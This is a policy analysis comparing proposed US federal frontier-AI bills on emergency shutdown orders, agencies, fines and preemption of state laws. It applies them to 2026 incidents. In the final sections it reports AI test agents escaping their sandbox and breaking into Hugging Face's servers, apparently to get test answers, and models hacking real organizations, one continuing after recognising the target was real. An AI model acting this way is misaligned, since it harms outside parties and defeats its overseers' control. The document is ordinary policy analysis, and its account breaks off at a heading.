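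Lieu's bill deals with this best. When writing the rule, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to prepare smaller steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The company would also have to warn users about an order. Section 8 also allows partial restrictions, but it would not require developers to tell their customers or help them switch.

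Section 8 makes it easier to end a mistaken order, because its orders expire and the department has to prove its case at a hearing. A Homeland Security order under Lieu's bill would have no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. A company's main remedy would be to go to the appeals court, which it could do immediately. The best law would combine Lieu's preparations for customers with section 8's expiry dates.

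Neither bill would compensate a company or its customers for a shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary. Compensation might make officials too reluctant to order shutdowns, but without it, companies have more reason to play down problems when they report incidents.

A company can also make mistakes with its own switch. It would probably reverse a needless shutdown quickly because it would be losing money. It is more likely to err by waiting too long to shut a model down.

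### Political misuse

A secretary who can shut down a company's main product could threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the company's donations or its refusal of a government contract. The threat alone might make the company comply, because few companies would risk weeks offline. Kennedy's bill avoids this danger by giving the government no power to order a shutdown.

Section 8 has several protections against misuse. The secretary would have to give reasons, Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the same facts could not support a second provisional order. But the department would not have to publish a provisional order, and no court could review it unless a final order followed. A secretary could shut down a critic's model for 45 days, perhaps during an election campaign, and then let the order lapse. The company could challenge the constitutionality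 of section 8, but the text does not clearly allow it to argue that a particular order was unconstitutional retaliation. The literal reading of "imminent catastrophic risk" makes such an order easier to justify.

Lieu's bill allows a company to sue at once, but it requires less explanation. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but with no deadline. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system pursuing any unintended goal, so an official who wanted a pretext could probably find one in the logs of any widely used chatbot. A judge could still enforce the requirement that orders be proportionate.

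The superintelligence ban's definition is imprecise, so whoever decided which systems it covers would have as much power as either secretary. A precise definition would leave less to one official's discretion.

A secretary could also misuse the power by protecting a friendly company. Under section 8, the secretary may decline to act on a licensed assessor's referral without explaining why. Homeland Security would have the same freedom. Requiring a short written explanation to Congress for each rejected referral would make favoritism easier to detect.

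Congress could reduce both kinds of misuse by involving a judge early. Anthropic's draft legislation would route a halt through a judge. Section 8 could keep its same-day orders but require a court to approve each one within about a week, in a closed session if the evidence was secret. Judges already review search warrants and surveillance requests on short notice, though few could assess a technical claim about a new model without expert help.

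## Agencies, start dates and penalties

All of these bills except the liability bills and Kennedy's give a federal official a new job, such as testing models, writing rules or signing emergency orders. How soon a bill would change anything depends on whether the official's post already exists, what staff and money it has, and what deadline Congress sets. CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests models when developers agree to it, already comes closest to doing this work, but it was in poor shape in late 2026.

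### CAISI at the end of 2026

By October the administration had given the center its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although S. 3952 still uses the older name. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In June, Trahan and Obernolte had put its annual funding at $15 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

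The administration hired a CAISI director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics told the Associated Press that the center might change or tone down its findings to suit the industry, while others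 thought being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money. A law that gave the center a permanent place in Commerce would probably not stop the White House from borrowing its staff.

The center still does useful work. Its 2024 agreements gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. In October the data company Scale AI, through a partnership with the center, published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge a model's chemical risks (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). But an office of this size could not also write regulations, license auditors and investigate incidents without many more people.

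### What the June 2026 order already assigns

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the main testing job to other agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). These agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", so the order, unlike most of the bills, sorts models by capability rather than training computation.

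The agencies also had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under which developers can show the government a model before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This change in priorities needed no new law, but it does little about an AI agent that breaks in without anyone intending it.

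Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery it creates, with the NSA running the classified tests. A statute that used the same machinery would not have to start from nothing. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act comes closest to doing this, since the NSA would carry out its mandatory reviews. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department, so the reviews would probably have to wait until those rules are written.

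Relying on the order has drawbacks. Its tests cover cyber abilities, so the NSA would need new ones for biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders cannot check classified tests, and a president can revoke the order at any time. The order also sets no fine for developers that don't take part.

### Energy, Homeland Security and a Commerce board

The AI Risk Evaluation Act assigns testing to the Energy Department, whose laboratories already handle classified weapons work and would be well suited to tests on nuclear and biological risks. But the department is not among the three agencies that McDermott lists for the June order, so it might have to repeat some of the NSA's work on hacking, and the bill does not require the two agencies to cooperate.

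Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would put Homeland Security in charge. The department's advantage is CISA, which deals with cyberattacks every day and helped set up the June framework. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in November, MeriTalk reports, or 268 times CAISI's budget. But that money is mostly for defending networks, and Gottheimer has asked whether the agency has enough people even for that. Deciding whether a model has hidden an ability from its monitors requires different experts.

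Warner and two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, have backed legislation for a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). A permanent board is attractive after a year in which CAISI lost two directors. If its members had fixed terms and came from both parties, the White House would also find it harder to control than CAISI. But the board would be slow to start, especially if the Senate had to confirm each member. It might suit the regular work of setting standards, with a single official keeping the power to act in an emergency.

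### What would be working on each date

Suppose the sponsors reintroduce their bills unchanged in January and the president signs them all on 1 February 2027.

| Date | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Other bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Duty to take part, release ban and fine apply | Emergency orders possible; public report due with each new model | Lawsuits under the AI LEAD Act |
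| 2 April (day 60) | – | – | H.R. 9363's center due |
| 2 May (day 90) | Energy program due | – | S. 3952's center and Homeland Security's rule on shutdown switches due |
| 31 July (day 180) | Tests running, if the program started on time | Three sets of rules and the incident reporting channel due | – |
| 27 January 2028 (day 360) | Plan for permanent oversight due | – | – |
| 1 February 2028 (one year) | – | Safety plans and registration due; large developers must have hired an auditor | – |
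| 31 July 2028 or later | – | Very large developers must have hired an IVO | – |

The 60-day deadline comes from the House Science Committee (2026) version of H.R. 9363. It is the shortest in the table and the easiest to meet, because the center already exists.

On the first day, little of the FRONTIER Act besides the emergency power would be in effect. The commerce secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security before making even a preliminary finding, so that post would have to be filled first. The secretary could fill it that day because the July text requires no Senate vote. If Trahan adds a confirmation requirement, she should also let an acting official serve until the Senate votes, or the emergency power could be unusable in the weeks after an incident.

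An early order would also rest on less evidence, because the department would not yet have published any methods for technical assessments under the act.

Developers might be unable to report incidents at first, because they have to use a channel that the under secretary has 180 days to set up. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises the sponsors for cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, but a developer whose model's weights were stolen in March 2027 might still have no way to file. Only the 24-hour report to law enforcement about an imminent danger to people does not depend on the channel. Congress could fill the gap by requiring a temporary email address from the first day.

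The three rulemakings due on day 180 cover minimum requirements for safety plans, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or plan are big enough to trigger new duties. Each normally needs a published proposal, a period for public comment and a reasoned answer to the main objections. Six months is a short time for a new staff to do this three times. The under secretary could skip the comment period for good cause, and a recent disaster might qualify, but companies could challenge that in court.

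If the rules came late, the deadline for safety plans would stay the same, so companies would write their plans from the list in the act without knowing the minimum requirements. They might have to rewrite the plans later.

The first audit would also come later than the act's deadline suggests. By 1 February 2028, a large developer must publish its plan and hire an auditor to check whether it follows that plan. A company that published on the last day would have nothing to audit yet, and the act sets no date for the auditor's first report. IVO assessments would take longer still. Even if the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO on the day its rules were due, the largest developers would have until 31 July 2028 to hire one, and the first report could come as late as the end of January 2029, two years after the signing.

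As written, the AI Risk Evaluation Act is faster. It could produce test results within months, and its plan for Congress would arrive before the first safety plans under the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act really creates an office

The bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office creates the under secretary in one line of the definitions, which says only that the commerce secretary appoints them. No section establishes an office, sets its size or lets it pay technical experts more than normal civil service rates. The bill authorizes no money, and its fees may cover only the cost of registering developers. Yet the under secretary would write all three sets of rules, review every incident report from developers, license the IVOs, settle disputes over redactions and advise on emergency orders. The June draft was better prepared, because it gave much of this work to CAISI and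 authorized ten times the center's current budget.

The sponsors have a partial answer. Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and auditors and IVOs paid by the developers would do much of the checking. The secretary could also lend the under secretary staff from CAISI and elsewhere in the department, so the office would not have to hire everyone before it opened. A bare definition also gives Congress less to argue about.

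Lending staff might be enough to open a reporting channel and draft the first rules, but it would work poorly for licensing IVOs. The under secretary has to decide whether every part of an applicant's method is adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and few people in government could judge that. With too few experts, the office would either license IVOs without properly checking their methods or license none.

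Politics may partly explain why the office gets only one line. In its March framework, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*. A one-line office might attract less opposition than a large one. But the June draft fitted the White House's request better, because it built on an existing center, while the July bill gives rulemaking power to a new official.

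Congress could fix most of this with one page of text that establishes the office in its own section, moves CAISI's testing staff into it and restores the June funding. It could also copy the special hiring power from Romney's 2024 bill.

### Authorized money and real money

When a law authorizes funding, the agency cannot spend it until Congress provides the money in a separate appropriations law. Romney's lapsed bill would have authorized $50 million, and H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million for the center. The AI Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act would authorize no funding, and none of the four bills would appropriate money.

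A lack of funding could delay a law that Congress passed quickly. If the government were running on a stopgap funding law at the time, that law would usually bar agencies from starting new programs. The department could move existing money around within limits, but CAISI has little to move. The quickest remedy would be to put an appropriation in the same bill or in an emergency spending bill alongside it. That would bring the appropriations committees into the negotiation, but their members may be easier to persuade in the weeks after a disaster than a year later.

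### What the fines amount to

Consider a developer with revenue running at $65 billion a year. It takes in about $178 million a day, or $124,000 a minute.

| Violation | Daily fine | Share of a day's revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to register (FRONTIER Act) | $10,000 | 0.006% | 5 seconds |
| Breaking the plan, audit or reporting rules (FRONTIER Act) | Up to $1 million | 0.6% | 8 minutes |
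| Refusing tests (AI Risk Evaluation Act) | At least $1 million | 0.6% or more | 8 minutes or more |
| Breaking the other rules (AI Kill Switch Act) | Up to $2 million | 1.1% | 16 minutes |
| Defying an emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | Up to $10 million | 5.6% | 81 minutes |
| Defying a shutdown order (AI Kill Switch Act) | Up to $20 million | 11.2% | 2 hours 42 minutes |

The federal fines are still much larger than those in state law. Zweifel-Keegan notes that state laws on frontier models cap total penalties at $1 million to $3 million, which a federal fine of $1 million a day could exceed in four days. The federal fines also apply to each violation, so a company that broke several rules at once could owe several million dollars a day. Even so, a full year at $1 million a day comes to $365 million, which this developer would earn in just over two days.

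Because the fines are fixed amounts, they burden the smallest companies most. For a developer with $50 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine would equal about a week's revenue. A judge could impose less under the FRONTIER Act, but the AI Risk Evaluation Act sets a minimum of $1 million a day, so the same developer would owe more than its yearly revenue after 50 days of refusing to take part.

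Fines set as a share of revenue would avoid both problems. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be almost $2 billion for the larger company.

Penalties also depend on someone bringing a case. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general can sue for fines only after opting in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write, and the act sets no deadline for writing them. An under secretary who disliked state lawsuits could delay the regulations indefinitely, and enforcement would then depend on whether the Justice Department wanted to sue a leading American company.

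### After the harm

Fines work best when a company can still do what the law requires. A developer that has not published its safety plan owes more each day until it does, and the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply. Fines do much less about a single event. If thieves copied a model's weights and the developer reported the theft ten days late, a fine would not recover the weights, and the developer could owe at most $10 million for that violation, or 81 minutes of revenue for the larger company.

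Fines would go to the Treasury, not to the victims, who would need a liability law to recover anything. A fine also punishes breaking a rule rather than causing harm, so a company that followed an approved plan and reported on time could owe no fine even if its model caused a billion dollars in damage. This is reasonable for a careful company, but it means the size of the fine has little to do with the size of the disaster.

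Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties begin six months to a year after signature, so its fines would not apply to the incident that persuaded Congress to act, only to the responsible developer's later conduct.

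## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models, and a federal law would have to settle what happens to them. Congress could override them (preemption) or set a federal minimum and let states go further. Negotiators who agree on safety plans, audits and incident reports can still disagree about preemption, because it determines who writes future rules.

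The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Some safety groups welcomed the draft's rules for developers, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes the ban on state regulation as the biggest controversy over the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and the heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no". On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the ban, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

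Delay also favors opponents of an override, because the state laws stay in force while Congress argues. Supporters gain nothing until a bill passes, so they have a reason to insist on the override in any bill that looks likely to become law.

### Earlier attempts and the December 2025 order

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget reconciliation bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed the bill 215–214 in May, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because talks on a softer version had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it.

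Republican leaders tried again that November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The final version of that year's defense bill, which the Senate passed on 17 December, did not include that language.

Six days before that vote, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband program. The order cannot cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued this since the week of the signing,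 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration has influenced state law even without winning a case. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. In Utah, a Republican bill on frontier models passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Illinois still passed SB 315 five months after the order.

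The Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that companies need a consistent standard they can follow in all 50 states. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might leave some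 states.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as AI adoption speeds up. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws, which mostly bind a few very large companies.

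Those companies still face only a limited patchwork of state laws. Zweifel-Keegan found the June draft "remarkably similar" in scope to all three state laws, so a developer could probably meet them with one safety plan and some extra paperwork. The complaint about a patchwork would be stronger if more states passed laws that differed from one another.

Obernolte and Trahan base their argument more on the nature of the danger. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they acknowledge the "serious work" behind many state efforts but argue that AI's risks cross state lines. A model trained in California can help an attacker in Ohio, and neither state has the intelligence agencies or classified laboratories to judge the threat. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, the legal research group LawAI argued that the country needs a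 proper federal system for such national security risks.

These are good arguments for a federal law, but Congress could act on them without overriding stricter state laws. LawAI itself wanted a narrower override than the one in the June draft. The Commerce Department could still act on an incident report if the company also had to send one to California. The national security argument is more persuasive against state rules that would make a company reveal secret test results or hold back a model that the federal government had cleared.

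### The case for a federal minimum

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy". He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. CSIS also describes the states as laboratories, and found that modest laws close to industry practice passed while the strictest bills failed. The federal bills have already borrowed from state bills. The June draft, for example, adopted the outside audits that set the Illinois bill apart.

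States can also act sooner than Congress. California's law has been in force since January 2026, while Congress still had only bills and drafts in December. Lau and colleagues think states may again move faster because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

Keeping state laws would also provide a backup if federal enforcement turned out to be weak. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. This worry is reasonable because CAISI has a small budget and lost two directors in a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would accept an override only as part of a strong federal system, and only for the specific responsibilities that Congress takes over. It also wants people to keep their right to sue under state law.

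The main objection to a federal minimum that states can exceed is that the strictest large state could set the rules for the whole country. A developer publishes one safety plan nationwide, so if California demanded more, users in Texas would get the California version. Butler responds that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own, and that courts could settle direct conflicts under ordinary constitutional rules.

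### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would do

Section 9 of the bill text that Trahan's office published in July limits the override to three subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or assessments, or report safety incidents to a government. They could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies.

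The July clause is much narrower than the June one. According to Trahan's office, the June draft would have overridden a California law that makes AI companies disclose summaries of their training data. Section 9 would probably spare that law, because the section covers training disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk. But the July clause is harsher in one respect, since it has no expiry date. The June draft's ban would have lasted three years, which Fiefia criticized, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

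Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California would lose its requirements for published safety plans and incident reports. New York's similar requirements start only in January 2027, so they might last a few weeks or months. Illinois would also lose the yearly audits it plans to require from 2028. The three states' whistleblower protections would probably survive, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has none.

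But the word "new" could defeat the sponsors' purpose. If "new" duties are those a state creates after the act passes, all three existing laws would survive. If they are duties beyond the federal ones, a state could keep any rule that copied the federal text. The sponsors' summary supports the second meaning, but judges often give such summaries less weight than the wording of the law.

Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill. If the sponsors' reading is correct, California would lose its incident reports and safety plans that day, but the federal reporting channel might not open for six months and the first federal plans would not be due for a year. Congress could prevent this gap by starting each part of the override when the matching federal duty begins.

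Section 9 would also protect companies from state AI laws even when the rest of the act does not cover them. Its definition of an AI developer has no compute threshold and includes almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company trained a model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the rest of the act, the act would not require it to report a theft of the weights, and no state could pass an AI law that did. ARI's condition would prevent this by limiting the override to the frontier systems that the federal law covers.

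Oddly, some tougher kinds of state law would survive. Section 9 does not mention liability. It also leaves out rules that require particular safeguards, such as a shutdown switch, unless the state also requires a disclosure, an audit or an official approval. California might therefore be able to set the baseline safety standards that its governor's advisers recommended in November, but it would have trouble checking whether companies met them.

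### The other texts

Trahan's revisions of 19 November would turn the override into what she calls "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. She has released only a summary, so it is unclear who would decide which laws are more protective. Fiefia's Utah bill is hard to classify because it would have allowed 15 days to report an incident, against 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, but would also have let whistleblowers sue. A court that compared whole laws would have to weigh the slower deadline against the right to sue. If it compared them clause by clause, it could keep the right to sue and discard the slower deadline. Congress should specify clause-by-clause comparison.

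The SAFE AI Act outlined by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would also leave stronger state protections in place. The AI Risk Evaluation Act has no clause on state law, so under the ordinary rule a state law would give way if a company could not obey both laws or if the state law obstructed Congress's goals. Few state laws on safety plans or incident reports would conflict with a duty to hand a model to the Energy Department.

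| Text | State laws it would override | State laws that would stand |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | General laws; rules on AI use, minors and state agencies |
| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal act | More protective laws |
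| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Not yet drafted | Stronger protections |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Only those that conflict with it | Almost all |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None by itself | All, unless a court rules against them |

### A failed safeguard that only a state would hear about

Suppose New York amends the RAISE Act to require developers to report any serious safeguard failure. A frontier developer, Dogwood, then updates its model and accidentally disables the filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. Staff notice after nine days, repair the filter, and find no sign that anyone exploited the gap.

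Dogwood would have to report the failure to New York, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would not require it to file an incident report, because nobody touched the model's weights, no catastrophe happened, Dogwood never lost control of the model, and the model did not deceive anyone. The regular risk summaries that large developers would send to the Commerce Department would cover only internal use. If Dogwood were one of the largest developers, its licensed assessor might mention the failure in the assessor's next report, up to six months later.

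Section 9 would also override New York's rule, because it would bar states from requiring reports of any "material failure of a safety mitigation". The bill would not require these reports itself.

Under Trahan's revisions, New York could keep the rule because it is more protective. Her plan to cover near misses might also require Dogwood to report to the Commerce Department. The rule would also survive under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, but New York would be the only government entitled to a report.

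### Whether an incident makes an override easier to pass

A serious incident could help a clause overriding state AI laws pass, because few members would want to vote down a safety bill over one clause, and members in a hurry read long bills less closely. But an incident would also make it harder to defend taking powers away from the states, especially if the first report of what went wrong had been made under a state law.

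In the House, the proposed override has shrunk at each step since 2025, but incidents explain little of this. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the June draft during seven weeks of consultation, most of them before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, though the sponsors had also improved the sections on audits and reporting. Trahan proposed her federal minimum 16 days after voters gave Democrats both chambers. The Senate negotiators' draft followed the summer's break-ins but would still override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

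A recorded vote soon after an incident would be the clearest evidence. If senators voted on removing the override of state laws from a safety bill, one could compare the result with the 99–1 vote of 2025, though the 2025 moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Another useful sign would be whether groups like Public Knowledge kept supporting a bill after emergency negotiations widened its override.

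State legislatures could change the politics before then. If they pass more frontier AI laws in 2027, the industry will have a stronger complaint about inconsistent rules, but more governors and attorneys general will have a law to defend.

Congress could avoid the dispute by passing a bill with no clause on state law, like the AI Risk Evaluation Act. But that bill would lack the provision the White House most wants from a federal AI law, so Trump might refuse to sign it. A narrow override that expires after a few years is probably the quickest compromise to write, because the July bill already has the narrow wording and the June draft has the time limit.

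## Which incidents each bill would reach

The earliest frontier bills grew largely out of fears about weapons, but the best-documented incidents of 2026 were break-ins by AI agents during companies' own tests. If each bill had been in force as written since January 2026, with its offices staffed and its reporting channel open, its reach in each incident would depend on whether it covered the developer, whether the developer had broken a duty beforehand, whether the developer had to report the event, and whether an official could have stepped in.

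### The incidents of 2026

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. In July it tested its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Agents left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running one unreleased model carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also copied private test data into a public dataset. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on four other services.

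Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were getting online without permission. Security staff dealt with a related problem on 5 July, but their leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another, and testing resumed. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore left out the warnings in May and June.

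OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found three in which its models had entered real organizations' systems, according to Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left the tests connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognizing that the system was real, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic found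 all three only in late July, and two of the organizations had not noticed anything.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

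The US outages of November may have had nothing to do with AI agents. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded all US flights for several hours on 13 November. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists failures over the next four days at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. Several of these organizations blamed ordinary causes such as a software bug, an internal update or scheduled maintenance, and officials saw no evidence of a cyberattack. Herbert Lin of Stanford told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*) that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely, but he could not rule it out.

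### Seven cases against the bills

The table adds three cases that have not happened on a large scale: a biological attack aided by a model, the theft of a model's weights, and harm from a model that is either foreign and open or below the compute threshold, which takes two rows. "Breach" means the developer had broken a duty before the event, and "halt" means a government order to stop or restrict the model. The table omits the voluntary testing bills because they impose no such duties on developers.

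| Incident | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Liability bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Developer covered; no breach, report or halt | Breach possible; report due; halt arguable | Probably exempt as testing | Hugging Face could probably sue |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations | Developer covered; no breach, report or halt | Report probably due for one case; halt unlikely | Probably exempt as testing | The organizations could probably sue |
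| OpenAI models open Australian files | Developer covered; no breach, report or halt | Report probably due; halt unlikely | Probably exempt as testing | Possible, but little to claim |
| US outages, on the official account | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Biological attack aided by a model | Test before release; no report or halt | Breach possible; report due above 50 casualties; halt possible | Report and halt possible after ten deaths | Victims could sue the developer |
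| Theft of model weights | No report or halt | Breach possible; report due; halt would not bind the thief | Nothing | Doubtful |
| Open foreign model above 10^26 operations | Covered on paper | Covered on paper | Only companies that host it | Hard to collect |
| Model below 10^26 operations | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | Possible if a US court can reach the developer |

### Why the same break-in is covered and not covered

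The AI Risk Evaluation Act defines loss of control broadly enough to include the Hugging Face attack, but treats it only as something to test for. The Act's ban applies to deployment, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which the company kept internal. If OpenAI had taken part in the testing program, it would have complied with the Act before, during and after the attack.

A coalition of state attorneys general instead contends that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). That is a natural word for agents that got loose on the internet, but a court would probably read the act's definition of deployment more narrowly, since OpenAI did not provide anyone with access.

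The definition of deployment also arguably covers giving a model to an independent evaluator, because the act makes no exception for evaluators, but it does not cover testing the same model only in-house. The FRONTIER Act avoids this difference by excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation from its definition.

The FRONTIER Act would reach the Hugging Face attack because its duty to report loss of control applies even if the model is unreleased and does no damage. The model would have to exceed 10^26 operations, which it probably does, since OpenAI calls it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If getting online without permission counts as loss of control, the 72-hour reporting period would have started in late May, when OpenAI's team noticed it. A report filed by a 31 May deadline would have given the under secretary almost six weeks' notice before the agents ran code at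 Hugging Face on 11 July. If OpenAI had not reported until 21 July, it would have been 51 days late and could have owed up to $51 million.

Because the bill doesn't define loss of control, OpenAI could argue that an agent briefly getting online is only a security flaw. If every such escape counted, the more than 80 cases in the California complaint would each have led to a federal report. That may be too many for a small office to investigate, but the government would have known that the problem was not a single accident. The definition should cover any agent that leaves its test environment and reaches outside systems.

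Whether OpenAI had broken a duty beforehand depends on what it had committed to in its safety plan. If it had committed to monitoring cyber tests closely and stopping them at the first escape, continuing them after May would have been a violation. A vaguer plan might have allowed it.

An early report would not have given the government much power. The under secretary could have ordered an outside assessment whose scope the company did not choose, but not repairs to the test environment. The commerce secretary could have halted the tests only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Once the attack began, the secretary would have gone nine days without knowing whom to order to stop. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but nobody connected it to OpenAI until 20 July. By then OpenAI had begun stopping the tests itself.

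Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the attack because the bill exempts structured testing, even though the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

### An accident or a loss of control

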